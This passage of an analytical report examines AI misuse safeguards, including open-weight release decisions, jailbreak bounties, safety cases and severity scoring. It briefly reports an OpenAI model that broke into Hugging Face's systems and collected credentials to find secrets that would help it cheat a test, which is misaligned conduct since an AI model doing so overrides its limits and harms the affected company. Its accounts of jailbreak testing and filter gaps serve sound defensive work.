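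OpenAI also asked whether the release would give people much more help with biology than other open-weight models did. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the altered version scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. Wallace and colleagues had not trained the competing models to be harmful, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added.

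This test is a much better basis for a decision than a refusal rate. The assumed attacker had more money than most criminals, and the comparison with o3 gave the scores a reference point. But the test reflects what OpenAI could do in August 2025, and people can keep altering the model for as long as copies exist. A better training method or a new set of tools could make the same weights more dangerous in 2027. If that happened, OpenAI could not recall the model, which has over 3 million downloads a month according to Casper and colleagues. A developer therefore needs a safety margin for future improvements in methods and tools, but nobody has a good way to estimate how large it should be.

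### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar assessment a year later. The American company had just published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, which were not among the most capable available. The company tested the models for dangerous abilities and general misuse, and fine-tuned them to find the worst they could do. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. For example, FAR.AI tested whether it would help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research tested it for scheming and sabotage.

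The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It considered not only whether test scores were similar, but also whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Considering ease of use is sensible because a novice may get more from a convenient model than from a slightly more capable one.

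Marginal risk is the right measure of what one release changes, but a poor limit on the combined effect of many releases. If ten companies each publish a model 5% more capable than the last, none adds much, yet the final model is 63% more capable than the one they started from. Judging releases by marginal risk also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. After Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, a company could release a similar model and truthfully say that it added little. OpenAI's question about the "High" level avoids this problem because the answer doesn't depend on what competitors have published.

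### Releasing in stages

Thinking Machines Lab proposes that a developer choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports, and widen access as more evidence comes in. A model might start behind a monitored API, move to hosted fine-tuning, and become downloadable after defenders have had time to prepare. A model too risky to publish today might be acceptable once the flaws it can find have been fixed.

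For a staged release to work, the developer has to measure something that could lead it to halt the next stage. Defenders' progress is a more useful measure than misuse of the hosted version, which will underestimate the risk because a patient attacker can wait for the weights. For hacking, the developer could count how many of the serious flaws found by the model have a fix, and how many affected computers have installed it. A fixed delay, such as Z.ai's two weeks for GLM-5.3, doesn't depend on these figures. For biology, it's harder to say what a few months of preparation would achieve, because human bodies can't be patched like software.

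Casper mentions another intermediate stage, in which the developer publishes most of a model's layers and keeps the rest on its own servers. Nobody could run the complete model without the developer, who could still cut off a user. The developer would have to find out how much it would cost outsiders to rebuild the missing layers, and whether the split model ran fast enough for anyone to want it. Splitting the model would also take away some of the independence that makes people choose open weights.

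### Tiers of openness

Unlike staged release, which concerns one model over time, a tiered scheme sets release conditions in advance for models of different abilities. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose in *Beyond the Binary* that openness should depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety instead of ideology or commercial pressure. They found no common standard for such decisions, so one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

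Companies would need to agree on what puts a model in a tier. One rule for all open models would be too crude, because they vary widely in size. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others. Size is easy to measure, but it is a rough guide to danger. It would be better to measure each model's abilities in biology and hacking after a serious attempt at tampering, with the same tests and budget for every company. Without a common budget, a developer could get its model into a lower tier by putting little effort into the tampering.

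### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

In December 2026 DeepSeek, one of the best-known publishers of open-weight models, adopted a tiered scheme of its own. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a Chinese news report, sets out three levels:

| Level | Model's ability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
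|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Allowed |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the world's leading models | Analysis against "red lines", strict protective measures, explicit approval and a test without guardrails; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At least equal to the world's leading models | Forbidden unless DeepSeek shows, and records internally, a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

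Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that DeepSeek compares models separately in each risk area, so a model with mediocre overall scores can still face strict rules if it is unusually good at hacking. Approval to offer a model on DeepSeek's website or API does not cover publishing its weights. According to Inc. Russia, if a model fails at L3, DeepSeek can delay it, replace it with another version or limit particular abilities. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* adds that an ethics committee of at least seven people, possibly including outsiders, will oversee the policy, which DeepSeek will review at least once a year.

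This is a real change for a company that built its reputation on open models. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in the Bulgarian report, found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. Separate approval for weights is also the right design, because filters on DeepSeek's own service don't apply to a downloaded copy.

However, the strictest rule may seldom apply. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the leading closed models in hacking by several months. If that gap persists, DeepSeek's models will usually fall into L1 or L2 for cyberattacks, no matter how dangerous they become in absolute terms. The levels are also relative, so the same model could count as L2 in January and L1 in June if another company publishes something stronger in between.

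DeepSeek's test without guardrails may also be too weak. Exame describes it as a test with the online service's protections switched off. An attacker can go further and train the model for harm, as OpenAI did when testing gpt-oss. DeepSeek would need to do the same to find out how much harm the released model could do.

Much therefore depends on the red lines, which could set a fixed limit whatever competitors do. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek bases them mainly on expert judgement. For them to work, the company would have to define them as measurable test results, such as how much further a novice gets with the altered model than without it. It would also have to let outsiders check the margin, since they have no reason to trust a record kept inside DeepSeek.

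## Does restricting one model matter when others are available?

If Fable 5 refuses to help someone, they can download GLM-5.3 and ask again, or try Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The refusal makes a difference only if the alternatives are worse, harder to use or not yet available. Similarly, releasing one more open model changes little if ten like it are already online.

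### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

A method for estimating how much a release adds comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It borrows from the way computer security teams analyse threats, and has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
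3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Work out how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it can't show by itself that open models increased that danger.

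The method can lead to very different conclusions for different threats. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models had greatly increased the risk of fake intimate images, because people could adapt a model to a particular victim and run it on a phone. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had free tools for this, defenders could run the same tools first, and there was no known case of criminals successfully using an open model to do it. In making this judgement, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

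That was in February 2024, and a case from October 2026 looks worse. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The threat is a criminal with a few thousand dollars who wants to attack Firefox users. Skilled people could already work out a flaw from its published fix, and the main defence was to update browsers quickly. GLM-5.3 makes this work cheap, and nobody can ban a criminal who runs it privately. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, could respond by shortening the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it. It is unclear how much the skill of Epoch AI's researchers contributed, and a beginner might pay far more or fail. But the added risk no longer looks low, at least compared with a hosted model whose filters block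 requests to write exploits.

For example, a person with some laboratory training might use an open model to find out why their attempts to grow a known pathogen keep failing. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Models have improved a lot since then. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that it beat every human expert score on tests of biological knowledge, though results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive.

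GPT-5.5 is a closed model, and there is less evidence on open ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were right. One existing defence is the difficulty of the laboratory work. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a review by a security nonprofit, still describes the gap between what AI can compute and what someone can carry out in a laboratory as a significant constraint. New defences against a pathogen take a long time to develop. So there is some evidence that open models add to the biological risk, but nobody can yet say how much further the person in the example would get.

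Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and any unforeseen dangers.

### Preventing, displacing and delaying

A blocked attacker can give up, switch to another model or wait for a better one. Suppose 100 people are planning attacks, and each would have a 10% chance of success using Fable 5 without filters and a 6% chance using the best open-weight model. Without filters, about 10 attacks succeed. If filters block all 100 people, and 30 give up while 70 switch to the open-weight model, about 4 attacks succeed. The filters prevent about 6 attacks even though most of the attackers switch models.

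Half a year later, an open-weight model may offer the same 10% chance of success as Fable 5. The 70 people who switch to it would then succeed 7 times, so the filters would prevent only 3 attacks. These numbers are invented, but they show how a control that prevents harm today can end up only delaying it. The value of the delay depends on whether the attacks have become harder to carry out in the meantime.

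Restricting one model sometimes moves nearly all the misuse to other models. Blocking the technique that Amazon reported in Fable 5 probably prevented very little, because weaker models found the same flaws. In the chikungunya case, the platform had automated the switch to a competitor's model. Restricting a model still hinders attackers when the alternative is clearly worse.

### How far behind are the open models?

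Researchers usually express the gap as a *lag*, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI measures this lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used data on the length of tasks models can complete, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* explains. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, compares an open model's release date with the date a closed model first reached the same score (HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes his analysis in Japanese). CAISI runs its own tests, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro that Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) summarises.

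| Comparison | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| General ability on release day, 2024 to 2026 | Mostly 2 to 6 months | Raschka |
| General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Cyber ability, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
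| Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

People disagree partly because they measure the lag at different times. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in Raschka's ranking at the start of December, was 64 days behind on the day it came out. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

The estimated lag also depends on the test. Raschka put the earlier Kimi K3 at 95 days behind. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months because the model probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use. He also thought the lag had shortened but that "the months are denser now", meaning that models improve more each month than they used to. Epoch AI's four months is a large gap, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

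Open models may also fall further behind in cyber capabilities when closed models suddenly improve. AISI's comparison matched the open models with closed ones released by February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. Kimi K3, released in July, had not caught up with them. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

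But an average can hide the most important runs. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker who can try ten times needs to succeed only once. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real company's network should be harder to attack. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 was catching up with closed models on a different set of long attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on them. Closed models solved the first ones in early 2026, and K3 did so within months.

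There is no comparable series of estimates for biology. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading closed models there too, but this is a rough estimate for one model. GLM-5.2 scores close to closed models on two general science tests, though neither measures whether a model could help someone make a weapon. On graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91% and GPT-5.5 at 96%, but so many models now score above 90% that the test is of little use for comparing them. On another set of hard science problems, GLM-5.2 got about 75% and Mythos Preview 83%.

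All these lags are longer for people who want to run a model on their own equipment. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised processors. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading closed model on a general index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. An attacker can rent the larger models from a hosting company, but the company could notice what they were doing.

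### What a lag of five months can buy

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar models without safeguards. How much the lag helps depends on how fast defenders work.

Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Its developer gives it only to defenders, who find all 1,000 in the first month. Maintainers then write fixes and users install them, which removes 30% of the remaining flaws each month. If an open-weight model with the same ability arrives five months after the closed one, defenders will have had four months for repairs, and attackers can use the 1,000 × 0.7⁴, or about 240, flaws that are left.

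| Share fixed each month | Flaws left after a 2-month lag | After a 5-month lag | After an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 815 | 698 |
| 30% | 700 | 240 | 82 |
| 60% | 400 | 26 | 2 |

A longer lag helps very little if defenders are slow. At the 5% rate, defenders would close only another 117 flaws in three more months, whereas at a 30% rate they would close 575 more within the same five months. With no restriction, attackers and defenders would have got the model on the same day, when all 1,000 flaws were open.

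Early evidence from Project Glasswing suggests that maintainers fix reported flaws fairly slowly. By late May, they had fixed 75 of about 530, though many of the reports were recent.

The example assumes that attackers cannot use the closed model during the lag, which depends on filters, vetting and bans keeping them out. If attackers get past these controls, the developer may have announced a five-month lead that defenders don't have.

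### The case for open weights

In July 2026, after reports that some US officials wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models, a group of companies published a letter defending them. The letter had 77 signatories when it came out on 24 July, according to PPC Land. By 3 August it had more than 270, including Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which carries the full text.

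Much of the letter is about economics. Open weights let a university or small company build on an advanced model without training one, keep its data private and avoid depending on a single provider. The signatories concede that a developer can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Outsiders may also be unable to see when a closed model fails.

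They had a good example that month, when Hugging Face found that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. To reconstruct the attack, staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' filters blocked the work, because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

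OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was one of its own closed models, which had broken into Hugging Face during a test to look for secret information that would help it cheat. A ban on open weights would not have stopped this attack, and it would have taken away the tool that the investigators used.

The incident supports a narrower conclusion than the letter's. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. The filters were the immediate obstacle, and trusted access arranged in advance would have removed it. The Record reports that OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access afterwards, without the restrictive filters. Trusted access would not have kept the credentials in-house, which is a real advantage of running a model yourself. But GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job even though it was several months behind the best closed models. Defenders who need a private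 model for reading logs therefore don't necessarily need open weights for the model that is best at writing exploits.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and thought China would have to take part for the tests to work.

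He disagreed mainly with the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave biology as an example. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case, as it did with the Covid-19 vaccines.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain from rules that burdened open ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic did not sign the letter. The argument about biology is still sound. The letter's examples of successful defence all come from software, where a company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. They give no reason to think that giving everyone a model skilled in virology would protect more people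 than it endangered. Amodei presents his view as a concern that tests should settle, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

### When every release adds little

Many releases that each add little risk can together add a lot, and the problem is worse when the models are equally good. If five open models can all write the same exploit, withdrawing any one of them would not make attacks harder. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds no risk, even though the five releases together account for all of the added risk. Developers of closed models with weak filters can make the same argument, as long as another model's filters are just as weak.

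It helps to compare a new model with a fixed baseline as well as with the tools available today. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical situations, so a developer could also estimate what its model adds to the tools of, for example, January 2025. That estimate would keep growing as models improved, even if each release added little to the tools already available. Amodei's proposed tests could serve the same purpose if they had a fixed pass mark. Neither measure would withdraw the models already published, so at some point the remaining protection has to come from outside AI companies.

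### Defences that work against any model

A person who designs a dangerous virus on a computer still needs physical genetic material, and many laboratories buy it from companies that make DNA and RNA. In *DNA synthesis screening*, the company checks each order for sequences that could help make a dangerous pathogen, and can refuse the order or ask the customer what it is for.

The weak point of screening is its coverage. In 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and other technology leaders asked the US Congress to make screening compulsory, as TechYes' *Ai biological weapons open letter congress* reports. Their request suggests that not every seller was already required to screen orders. NTI considers a bipartisan biosecurity bill, introduced in the Senate that February, the most significant policy development of the period. Reliable public figures on the share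 of orders that sellers screen are hard to find.

Displacement could also leave screening with little protective effect, even if most sellers do it. If nine sellers in ten screen their orders, a buyer who knows the tenth can go there. Compulsory screening closes that route within one country, but buyers can still order from sellers abroad. Screening also works best for sequences that resemble known threats. The technology leaders' letter reflects a fear that AI will make it easier to design new threats, so sellers would have to keep improving their checks as the models improve.

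For software, the equivalent is to fix flaws and deliver the fixes faster. But developers of open-source software such as Firefox may publish the code for a fix before ordinary users receive the update, and in that interval attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. A short interval did little harm when working out an attack took a skilled person weeks. Epoch AI's Firefox result put the cost of doing so at $1,000 per release, so developers have good reason to keep the fix private until the update is ready, or to send the update out at once. Neither step helps a hospital whose old equipment cannot take updates.

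Organisations can also get better at detecting intruders. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses AI to sort warnings from ordinary activity, detected the attack in July. The company removed the intruding agent without knowing which model was behind it, but the agent had already spent a weekend inside the company's systems. Hugging Face then made several changes, including adding an alert that reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

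## How could a developer show that the whole package is strong enough?

A control can work as intended and still not be enough, as Hugging Face found in July. An AI developer may list its refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and bans, but even if these all work as intended, the list doesn't show how hard it is to get past them all or how much risk remains.

A developer could try to show that the whole package is strong enough by making a *safety case*. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the British Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. In a *control* case, the developer accepts that the model is capable enough and argues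 that the protections keep the risk low. Control cases are harder to make because they depend on what attackers will do.

### From a list to an argument

A simple control case for misuse has four parts:

1. Name the misuser and the harm.
2. Measure how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards.
3. Estimate how quickly the developer finds and fixes failures.
4. Compare the remaining risk with a limit set in advance.

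The first part has to be specific enough to test, because it determines what the others have to measure. Testers can try to disprove the claim that "a person with no laboratory training and $30,000 cannot get enough help to grow a known pathogen," but "our safeguards prevent misuse" is too vague to test. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends stating the tools, skills and resources an attack would need, and which attackers have them.

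The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a similar process in five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The description should cover measures that block harmful answers or keep attackers out, as well as measures that keep those safeguards working over time. The institute also wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or check what the developer has gathered. But the developer still sets the standard its safeguards must meet, so it could follow all five steps and accept a high level of risk.

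### Turning testers' hours into a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a full safety case for an imaginary developer. The misuser in this example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Experts first write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. The developer then pays skilled testers to get answers past the safeguards and records how long each tester takes. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model).

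Bans would interrupt this test, so the developer instead tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to open a new one to their record. A second team measures that time separately by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team cannot try.

The result is an estimate of *E(r)*, the extra time an attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards. Suppose someone using the unprotected model makes *Q* useful requests a day. The same *r* requests take *r/Q* days without safeguards and *r/Q + E(r)* days with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker ends up with the same chance of success either way, but reaches it later:

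*p*(protected, *r/Q + E(r)*) = *p*(unprotected, *r/Q*)

This delay reduces risk because some people give up. The yearly risk is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p(t) f(t) dt*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates *R* with the protected model available and again with no model available. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

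In the following invented example, each month of useful work costs an attacker two more months of getting past safeguards:

| Time a person will spend | People a year | Chance of success with no model | With the unprotected model | With the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0 | 0.5% | About 0 |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 9 months | 10 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.13 | 1.90 | 0.35 |

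Someone who spends three months on the protected model does only one month of useful work, so their chance of success is 0.5% instead of 2%. The unprotected model adds 1.77 expected successes a year, compared with 0.22 for the protected model. If the developer's limit is 0.25, the protected model passes. But if a universal jailbreak then removes the delay, the added risk rises towards 1.77, about seven times the limit.

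### How fast must repairs be?

The imaginary developer keeps testing after release and promises to bring the risk back down within a month of a warning, by restricting access if necessary. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In the simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still had months of work to do.

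They chose the simulation's settings as an illustration, so the three-month figure is not a finding about any real service. They also acknowledge that a slow response won't prevent harms that need only a few requests or a few days, such as the three-hour break-in by suspected ShinyHunters members. Safeguards against such attacks have to work from the start.

### Where experts have to guess

Expert judgement supports at least six of the claims in this safety case. Experts judge whether there are other routes to serious harm and whether the test requests are representative. They also estimate how many people will make an attempt, which the developer cannot determine by testing.

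Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false. For example, they assume that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. A model could also encourage more people to try, which would raise *a*. Their remedy is to choose cautious values, but the overestimates multiply. If a developer sets *a*, *D* and the chance of success each three times too high, it overestimates the risk 27-fold and may withhold a safe model.

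The calculation is still useful because people have to express their disagreements as specific numbers. For example, a critic who thinks attackers are more patient than the developer assumes can change *f(t)* and see whether the model still passes.

### A real case from February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all the company's models at the time. For known chemical and biological weapons, it rates the models' contribution to catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible". This rating is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, rather than a calculated yearly figure of the kind Clymer and colleagues propose.

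Anthropic made an inability case for its weaker models. In one trial, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic's threshold for concern was 2.8 times the internet-only score, or 70%. Opus 4 scored below the threshold, but its margin of error was 13 points, so Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed it. Anthropic gave stronger protection to Opus 4 and later models of similar ability. The trial measured planning, and Anthropic admits it's hard to infer from such tests how much a model would help with a real project lasting months.

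For the stronger models, Anthropic made a control case. It assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worried most about universal jailbreaks that leave the model's answers accurate. It paid up to $45,000 for each new one, and more than 100 people a month looked for them. It also hired firms to look for jailbreaks on criminal markets. From May 2025 until the report, Anthropic learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak that got past its filters. Testers found some privately, and repairs took longer than the company had hoped.

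| Claim | Main support | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker models add little risk | Tests of knowledge and planning | Novices getting much further with them in a realistic trial |
| Attackers need help over weeks or months | An assumption about attackers | One long session proving sufficient |
| Public universal jailbreaks are rare | Paid testing and market searches | A jailbreak circulating without Anthropic noticing |
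| Vetted users won't give attackers access | Vetting, monitoring and judgement | A stolen login from an exempt organisation |
| The filters run wherever they should | Regular tests on three platforms | Unfiltered traffic somewhere else |

The second claim matters most, but Anthropic wrote that it could not be confident about it, and its 2025 forecast shows why. It had expected an effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Even at one day in ten, an attacker with a 90-day project would have nine days of access. If the attacker could save questions for those days, the filters might cause little delay.

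The vetting claim also covers many people. One life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters, and a few hundred other users were also exempt. US government users with security clearances could use a separate service without the filters.

Some of the argument is not public. Anthropic described eight ways an attacker might get lasting help and redacted one of them entirely. The redaction may be necessary, but readers have to trust the company's judgement that the redacted route is adequately covered.

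### What the February report missed

The last claim in the table turned out to be false. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes what Anthropic disclosed in its next risk report, in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters had not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models to help train them. About 50,000 people had access. Outside firms had vetted them, but the vetting was often too weak to stop even a novice attacker. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of flagged messages.

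Anthropic used another model to search the old conversations, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely.

Anthropic's regular tests had sent the same prompts to three platforms to check that the filters blocked the same content on each, so they could not reveal a gap on a fourth route that nobody had included. Clymer and colleagues' example has a similar weakness, because its claim that the safeguards will stay in place rests on the developer's own commitments and on outsiders being unlikely to remove them. At Anthropic, an internal setting was enough to remove them. A developer therefore needs a complete inventory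 of the ways people can reach its models, and someone has to look for routes missing from it.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) makes a related criticism of the August report's section on misaligned AI. He argues that ruling out dangers the company has already thought about gives little information about those it has overlooked. The contractor platforms support his point, because none of the seven routes Anthropic published in February covered them.

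Outside review can catch weak reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different part of the February report, on AI systems automating research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding of very low risk. But a reviewer who checked only the argument about weapons might still have missed the unfiltered traffic, because finding it required looking in Anthropic's systems. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not.

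A limit set in advance is also less useful if the company can move it. In August Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon. A model used to cross it if it could "significantly help" an attacker, but now it must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said its models might meet the first description but not the second. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a company that changes a threshold its models may already meet should publish the result under both versions.

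### Scoring one jailbreak

In a safety case, the developer also has to explain what it will do when testers find a weakness in the safeguards. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

A reviewer scores the jailbreak on the four measures applied earlier to Amazon's finding (capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability) and adds up the scores. Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill with AI models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other.

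If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak has no quick fix or is more dangerous when combined with another, but they cannot lower it.

Two hypothetical jailbreaks might score roughly like this:

| Measure | Narrow bypass | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Low: saves a novice some time on one old flaw | Highest: gives experts much faster help with serious attacks |
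| Breadth | Zero: works on that flaw only | High: works on most kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low: needs many retries and skilled prompting | High: usually works first time |
| Discoverability | Zero: took months to find, and the tester kept it secret | Zero at first, for the same reason |
| Likely level | CJS-1 | CJS-3, rising to CJS-4 if the method leaks |

The developer could fix the narrow bypass in its next routine update. It should start fixing the universal one immediately, even though that bypass is secret, because a criminal might find it independently. Anthropic has promised to start on preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class.

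Capability gain depends on when the jailbreak is scored. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else did would have been severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score CJS-0. Scoring jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it brings back the problem with marginal risk. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak filters, jailbreaks of the first model become less severe on this scale even though they unlock the same attacks.

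The scale also measures one jailbreak at a time. Ten jailbreaks rated CJS-1 might mean that a filter has ten harmless gaps, or that it is generally unreliable. The developer still needs a safety case to show which is true.

### When testers find nothing

A failed search for jailbreaks is more convincing if the testers were at least as good as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring skilled people who own no shares in the company, paying them for success and giving them any information an attacker could get. Even then, real attackers may have more time, or use stolen accounts that testers cannot legally buy. Bounties also have to compete with what criminals would pay. If a universal jailbreak sells for more than $45,000, the person who finds one has a reason not to report it to Anthropic.

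Outside testers can also bring tools the company lacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers built an automated system that produced an effective universal jailbreak. The testers also pointed out where the company might need more evidence for its assumptions about attackers.

Test results go out of date when the filter changes. Anthropic changed its biology filters repeatedly after May 2025 and says it generally ran a new bounty before deploying a significant change, which is the right practice. A developer should state in its safety case which version testers attacked and which changes require a new test.

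Even a good test of the current version can miss rare failures. Fable 5's bounty testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. If equally skilled testers would find one every 10,000 hours on average, they would still find none in about 90% of 1,000-hour tests. At that rate, members of the public would find about ten if they later spent 100,000 hours trying.

The developer could secretly plant a serious weakness in a test copy of the service to see whether its testers find it. If they find it within a day, their failure to find anything else is more reassuring. If they miss it for a month, the developer learns that they can overlook serious weaknesses.

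## What do company commitments and laws add, and where do they stop?

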